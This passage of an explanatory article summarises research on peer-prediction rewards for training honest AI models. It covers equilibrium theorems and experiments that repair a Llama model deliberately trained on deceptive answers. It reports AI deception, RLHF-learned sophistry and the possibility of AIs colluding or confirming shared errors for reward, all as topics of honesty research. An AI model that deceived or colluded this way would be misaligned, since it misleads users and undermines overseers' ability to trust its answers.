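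In the theory, each AI has a private answer and can report it or distort it. If the AIs and the expert agree on how likely each combination of answers is, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected reward. That agreement is unrealistic, so Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker result without it. Honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough AIs and experts, and if the models' prior beliefs come from the same population and differ only by a limited amount. Neither theorem rules out collusion.

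In peer prediction, honesty means reporting what the AI believes, which may be false. This method avoids the risk of AIs learning the graders' errors, but if all the AIs share a misconception, they can earn rewards by confirming it to one another, which could reinforce it.

To test the method, the researchers damaged an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, in which one answer had a high peer-prediction score and the other had a low one. The second round of training restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

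Smaller experts also tended to be better at separating honest answers from deceptive ones. By contrast, models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. The researchers suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads because it can't solve the problem alone, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

The trend persisted when the researchers used models from different families, and when honest and deceptive models were equally common. This is some evidence against the worry that the expert was merely rewarding answers that resembled the majority. The trend also held for the reading model from the "U-Sophistry" experiment, which had learned to mislead through RLHF rather than being prompted to deceive.

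The method can fail when many of the AIs are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four AIs, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the AIs were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive AIs, but results were mixed with three.

The choice of expert also matters a lot. In one comparison, the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers. This means the developer needs some labels to choose the expert, even though the reward itself uses none, and has to hope that the best expert on those tasks will also work well on others.

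That hope looks weakest outside science and mathematics. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. Moral philosophy, the subject that worried Dickens, is much closer to the humanities than to mathematics.
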